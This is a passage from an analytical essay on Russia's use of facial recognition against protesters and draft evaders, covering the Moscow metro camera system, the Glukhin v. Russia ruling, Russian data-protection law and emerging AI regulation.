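The most commonly cited figure comes from OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023). *The stalker state* gives at least 595 known cases of facial recognition used against dissenters, 141 of them preventive, but does not explain how they were counted. OVD-Info had earlier recorded 454 detentions after protests in 2021, and 454 plus 141 is 595. The total therefore probably combines the 2021 detentions after protests with the preventive detentions in 2022, and includes no cases from other years.

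If so, the figure of 454 could be too high or too low. OVD-Info attributed the rise in 2021 to the monitoring of social networks as well as facial recognition, so cameras may not have identified all 454 people. Many people whom police hold for an hour also never tell a human rights group. Reuters took its figure of 141 from OVD-Info, so it doesn't independently confirm the scale. The interviews are independent evidence that the practice exists, but interviews with 29 people can't show how common it is.

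Police reports rarely mention facial recognition, so they do little to show when police have used it. OVD-Info found only six first-instance rulings in protest cases from 2021 that referred to facial recognition or something like it, and in four of them the defence raised it. In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights had to rely on indirect evidence to conclude that Moscow police had used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester.

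### Beyond Moscow

In September 2020 the authorities were planning to install the cameras in ten pilot cities, including at the entrances to apartment buildings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (2020). By October 2023 the Russian company NtechLab said its system was working in 60 regions, up from five in 2021, VSquare reported. Meduza's *These wonderful cameras* (2024) describes leaked Kremlin documents in which a secretive government agency is assigned to build a single nationwide network.

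The war slowed this less than one might expect. NtechLab and VisionLabs, another Russian supplier to Moscow, had used chips from the American company Nvidia, which stopped sales to Russia in March 2022. But customs records cited by Masri show that at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products reached Russia through third parties between April and October 2022. The suppliers say little about how their software is used. A VisionLabs executive said he didn't know of it being used in the metro for anything except fare payment, although the city's transport department had named VisionLabs as the source of Sfera's technology.

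OVD-Info reports that the state has also used facial recognition to find men for the military draft. It says Kyrgyzstan, where many Russians fled to avoid the draft, has joined the Russian system. In August 2026 police detained about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro and took them to police stations, according to Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* ("Russia's Interior Ministry reports detaining 140 migrants in the Moscow metro"). The ministry said they were on a register of people in the country illegally and credited the detentions to "the newest technology", which the newspaper Argumenty Nedeli identified as facial recognition.

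The government defends the cameras by saying they catch criminals. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in August 2026 that Sfera was running in 60 regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in a year, according to Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц* ("Sobyanin reports 30,000 detained thanks to facial recognition"). He also said that car thefts, robberies and burglaries in Moscow had fallen by a factor of tens in recent years, though he mostly credited the police.

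Sobyanin made the claim while leading his party's list in an election, but it is plausible. His figure of 30,000 is far higher than the 141 preventive detentions that OVD-Info knows about, and most people the cameras catch may well be ordinary suspects. But he called all 30,000 "criminals", and wanted lists also include people who have not been tried or whose crime was political. Martynov, who was sentenced to six years for running a newspaper and a university, would presumably be counted as a criminal if he were caught in the Moscow metro.

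*Mass Surveillance in Russia Expands Rapidly Since Ukraine Invasion* (The Moscow Times, 2023) reports nearly the opposite assessment from surveillance experts, who told the newspaper's Russian service that the system had been more effective at finding anti-war activists and draft dodgers than at fighting crime. The mayor's figure makes this hard to believe as a claim about numbers. The experts' claim that the authorities deliberately keep such arrests unpredictable to spread fear is stronger, because a few hundred detentions may be enough for that.

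### Would better software help?

Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021) mentions reports of people whom the system misidentified, and accuracy is a common worry about facial recognition everywhere. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the metro's cameras make 2,000,000 scans in a day and produce one false match per 100,000 scans, or 20 false alerts. Suppose also that 50 people on the watch list pass through and the software recognises 90% of them, which gives 45 true alerts. Because so few passengers are on the list, 20 of the 65 alerts, or 31%, would send the police after innocent passers-by, even though the software is right about almost everyone it scans.

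Now suppose that engineers cut false matches by 90% and the software recognises every listed face. Suppose also that ten of the 50 people on the list are there only because they went to a demonstration.

| Invented example | Original software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 20 | 2 |
| True alerts | 45 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 31% | 4% |
| Protesters stopped | 9 | 10 |

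The improvement helps the 18 passengers whom police no longer stop by mistake, but it leaves the protesters worse off, because the tenth one used to get through and is now stopped too. Each of the protesters' stops counts as a success for the software because it can only check whether a face is on the list, not whether it should be there.

Mistaken identity can sometimes be cleared up. After the April 2021 rally, OVD-Info reports, one lawyer brought two witnesses to confirm that his client had not been there, and police released a man they had pulled off a train because their four videos could not show for certain that he was the person they wanted. But police correctly identified Chernyshov all five times they detained him in the metro between May and September 2022, the last time overnight and in handcuffs.

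## AI rules where no independent body can enforce them

A rule on whose face may go on a watch list might have protected Chernyshov, if someone had been able to make the police follow it. Martynov does not seem to have said in his lectures or recent broadcasts what rules he would want for AI. His known work on the ethics of AI dates from his years as a university lecturer and deals with machines that act without a human decision.

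### Martynov on machines that decide

In the conference talk that HSE wrote up, Martynov complained that films like *Terminator* and predictions of mass unemployment distract people from the real problems. As an example of a real problem, he cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that until now only people have acted in history, as soldiers, voters or economic agents, but that in future other systems will make decisions and act on them too.

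He developed this in *Этика автономных машин* ("The ethics of autonomous machines"), a 2019 article in the philosophy journal Logos. He expects armies to adopt robots that act independently because the advantage will be too great to refuse. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, might approve if fewer people die. A follower of Kant would see an important difference between a person deciding to kill and a machine deciding to. Martynov thinks the utilitarian overlooks a danger. Robots might defeat an enemy without killing anyone, and if nobody dies in a war, there is no reason to spare civilians or make peace. War would begin to merge with police work. He concludes that the main problem with such weapons is their autonomy, not their ability to kill.

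Events have so far supported the part about autonomy. The Moscow Times' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026) ("Nvidia mini-computer found in self-guiding Russian drones") reports that, according to Ukrainian specialists, a small American computer now makes the decision to strike in some Russian drones. In earlier models, AI helped the drone cope with jamming, but a human operator still steered it to the target. These drones kill people, so they don't support his idea of a bloodless war.

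The cameras in the Moscow metro fit that idea better, although Martynov did not apply it to them. They let the police stop people without violence, so a government can use them against many more people.

### Who can act against the police

Suppose a supermarket secretly scans its customers' faces. In a country with independent institutions, a data protection agency can fine the supermarket, a customer can sue it, and a newspaper can embarrass it. These checks work because the supermarket doesn't control the agency, the courts or the newspaper.

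Roskomnadzor is responsible for data protection when the Moscow police use facial recognition, but it also blocks websites for the government. The courts have mostly sided with the police. Novaya Gazeta, which investigated the cameras in 2019, no longer exists.

Russia does, however, enforce its data protection law in some cases. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that in April 2026 police searched Novaya Gazeta's offices for 13 hours and arrested one of its columnists, Oleg Roldugin, on charges of illegally gathering and using personal information. Whatever Roldugin did, investigative reporters can hardly work without gathering information about people who don't want them to, so the state can use a privacy rule against the press while exempting its own cameras.

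### Consent and its exceptions

Russia's 2006 personal data law requires anyone processing biometric data, such as a face template, to get the person's written consent. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the version in force in 2019 waived consent for the administration of justice, defence, security, counterterrorism, transport security, anti-corruption work and "operational-search activities", the Russian term for investigative police work. The metro falls under transport security. A 2017 government decree required its highest-security stations to have cameras that could identify "target persons", and gave the police and the FSB access to the data. These exemptions left the regulator, Roskomnadzor, with little to enforce in the metro, although it could still enforce the consent rule against a private business such as a shop.

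In 2018 police detained Alyona Popova, a women's rights activist, for protesting alone outside parliament against a deputy whom several journalists had accused of sexual harassment. Her case file included footage that zoomed in on her face, and she concluded that the authorities had used facial recognition on her. In October 2019 she sued Moscow's Department of Information Technologies and the city police, asking the court to rule the practice illegal. A district court dismissed the case within weeks. She sued again, with the opposition politician Vladimir Milov, over cameras at the entrance to a rally, and they lost in March 2020.

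The Moscow City Court's view that the city's video storage system holds no biometric data makes such cases very hard to win. If footage becomes biometric only when someone runs facial recognition software on it, the city doesn't need consent to film. The police, who can have the software run, are covered by exceptions to the consent requirement. A plaintiff has to prove that the police used the software, but the police don't have to keep a record of using it.

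In late 2019 the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda called for a moratorium on mass facial recognition until there were proper safeguards. Only the authorities that ran the system could grant one, and they expanded the system instead. According to the European Court of Human Rights, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition by September 2020, and the city had more than 220,000 cameras in 2022. In 2021, when Russia was still a member of the Council of Europe, a Council committee recommended a democratic debate on live facial recognition in public places and the possibility of a moratorium.

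The state passed new laws, but they dealt with other problems. A law of April 2020 set up a five-year experiment with AI in Moscow, starting that July. Companies that joined could process anonymised personal data without consent, and the city government would decide how owners of cameras shared their images with the authorities. The lawyer Kirill Koroteyev, of the human rights group Agora, was among the law's critics. An obvious weakness is that the law put the city, which runs the largest camera network in Russia, in charge of the rules. Anonymisation is also doubtful protection for pictures of faces, since the police have everyone's passport picture to compare them with.

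The biometric data law of December 2022 was stricter, at least towards business. It forbids companies to turn away customers who refuse to provide biometrics, and it required banks and others that had collected face and voice data to move it to a central state system by the end of September 2023. The law protects people from careless companies, but partly by moving their data to a system from which the police and the FSB can obtain it.

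### A cardboard man in the metro

The only court that ruled against the cameras was outside Russia. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for repeatedly breaking the rules on protests. The figure held a banner that described Kotov's situation and included an obscenity.

The next day, the metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them identified him, but by 26 August the officers had his name and address. By his account, they went to his home on 30 August, did not find him there, and arrested him about an hour later at a metro station, where they told him that the cameras had identified him.

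A lone demonstrator in Russia does not have to notify the authorities unless he uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A district court decided that the cardboard figure of Kotov was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 rubles, then about 283 euros. He appealed, arguing among other things that the police may use operational-search activities only to investigate crimes, and his offence was administrative. Russia's Constitutional Court had interpreted the law this way in 1998. The Moscow City Court rejected his appeal, saying that the police had collected the evidence in accordance with the Police Act.

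In July 2023 seven judges in Strasbourg unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights. They found a violation of Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, because he had been peaceful and had obstructed nobody, and the Russian courts had considered only whether he had broken a rule.

Glukhin's claim under Article 8, the right to private life, was harder to decide because the judges had to establish that the police had used facial recognition at all. Russian law did not require officers to record its use or tell the person concerned. The judges inferred it from how quickly the police had identified Glukhin, which nobody explained in any other way. The government also did not deny using it, and cited the decree on metro cameras in its defence.

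They accepted that the police had some legal basis for their actions, but had "strong doubts" that the law was good enough. The exception for the administration of justice seemed to cover any court case, however trivial. The law did not limit whom the police could look for, and the government could not point to any procedure for authorising searches, anyone who supervised them, or any remedy for people who complained.

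The judges then asked whether the search had been "necessary in a democratic society". They reasoned that more intrusive methods need stronger justification, and that live facial recognition needs the strongest. The data were also especially sensitive because they revealed Glukhin's political opinions. The government could cite only a minor offence involving a piece of cardboard. The judges found no "pressing social need" and warned that such searches could discourage other people from protesting.

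The judges expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general, and they acknowledged that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends on modern methods of identification. A government that uses the same cameras to find a murderer can therefore argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

The European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay Glukhin 9,800 euros in damages and 6,400 in costs by early January 2024. Russia almost certainly did not comply. The Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the government stopped communicating with the court that month. The court kept its jurisdiction over events before 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. But under a Russian law of June 2022, the authorities do not carry out the court's judgments that became final after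 15 March of that year.

### New rules in 2026

Russia is discussing a general law on AI, which may take effect on 1 September 2027. Companies and legal experts have taken part, but Mirny, writing for the science publication T-invariant, thinks the discussion is mainly about control rather than technological development. His headline, *Punished for a Prompt*, suggests that this control would extend to ordinary users.

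The state is also using more AI. UNN's *Kremlin intensifies digital repression* reports that Roskomnadzor has $29.2 million for an AI system to filter internet traffic. The claim comes from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which is not a neutral source, but it is consistent with the Russian draft plan to use AI against VPNs. If it is right, the agency that should protect Russians' data will run one of the country's most intrusive AI systems. In November 2026 the education minister promised schools a "sovereign" chatbot that would be safe for children. The Moscow Times described it as having built-in censorship and propaganda.

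Mikhailovsky (2025) takes a more favourable view of Russian policy. He sees "sovereign AI" as a framework in which government, industry and science can talk to each other, and argues that Russia's AI Ethics Code involved more collaboration between disciplines than critics usually admit. He may well be right, and such collaboration may lead to better products. But the code is voluntary, and the three groups do not include the people under surveillance, such as passengers on a watch list.

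The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, calls Russia a "catching-up" autocracy that does not yet use AI to its full potential. That leaves some time to make rules, but most of the people making them want to use AI themselves.

### Is law still worth having?

Even unenforced law is arguably useful because it creates a record. To fine Glukhin, the police had to write dated reports and request footage from 22 cameras by letter, and these documents later helped him in Strasbourg. But such records protect only people the police charge, so a government worried about leaving them can use preventive detention instead.

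An outside court can also set standards for other countries. *Glukhin* matters more in the 46 states still in the Council of Europe, where a protester can cite it before a judge whose ruling the government may have to obey. Russia also helps to shape some international standards, and not always for the better. The Moscow Times' *WaPo* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that Russia and the United States removed a requirement for human control over military AI from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons. Each had about ten lawyers at the talks in Geneva, nearly twice as many as any other country. The rule that most directly answers Martynov's 2019 objection may therefore not apply to the machines that worried him.

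Foreign suppliers are easier to regulate than the Russian police, since their own governments have authority over them. But Nvidia's chips kept reaching Russia after the company stopped selling there. The Insider reports that Russia pays a premium to import chips through semi-legal schemes, and that authoritarian governments sell and exchange surveillance technology among themselves.

Foreign AI developers have been blocking Russian users, and Russian companies have similarly responded by buying access through middlemen. According to The Moscow Times, there were almost no such sellers at the end of 2025 and about 50 by August 2026. GPTunneL, a Russian company that resells AI services, estimates this grey market at 100 to 150 million rubles a month, against 700 million for legal suppliers. Restrictions seem to make foreign AI harder to get in Russia, and probably more expensive, but higher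 prices are likely to deter small businesses long before they deter the police.
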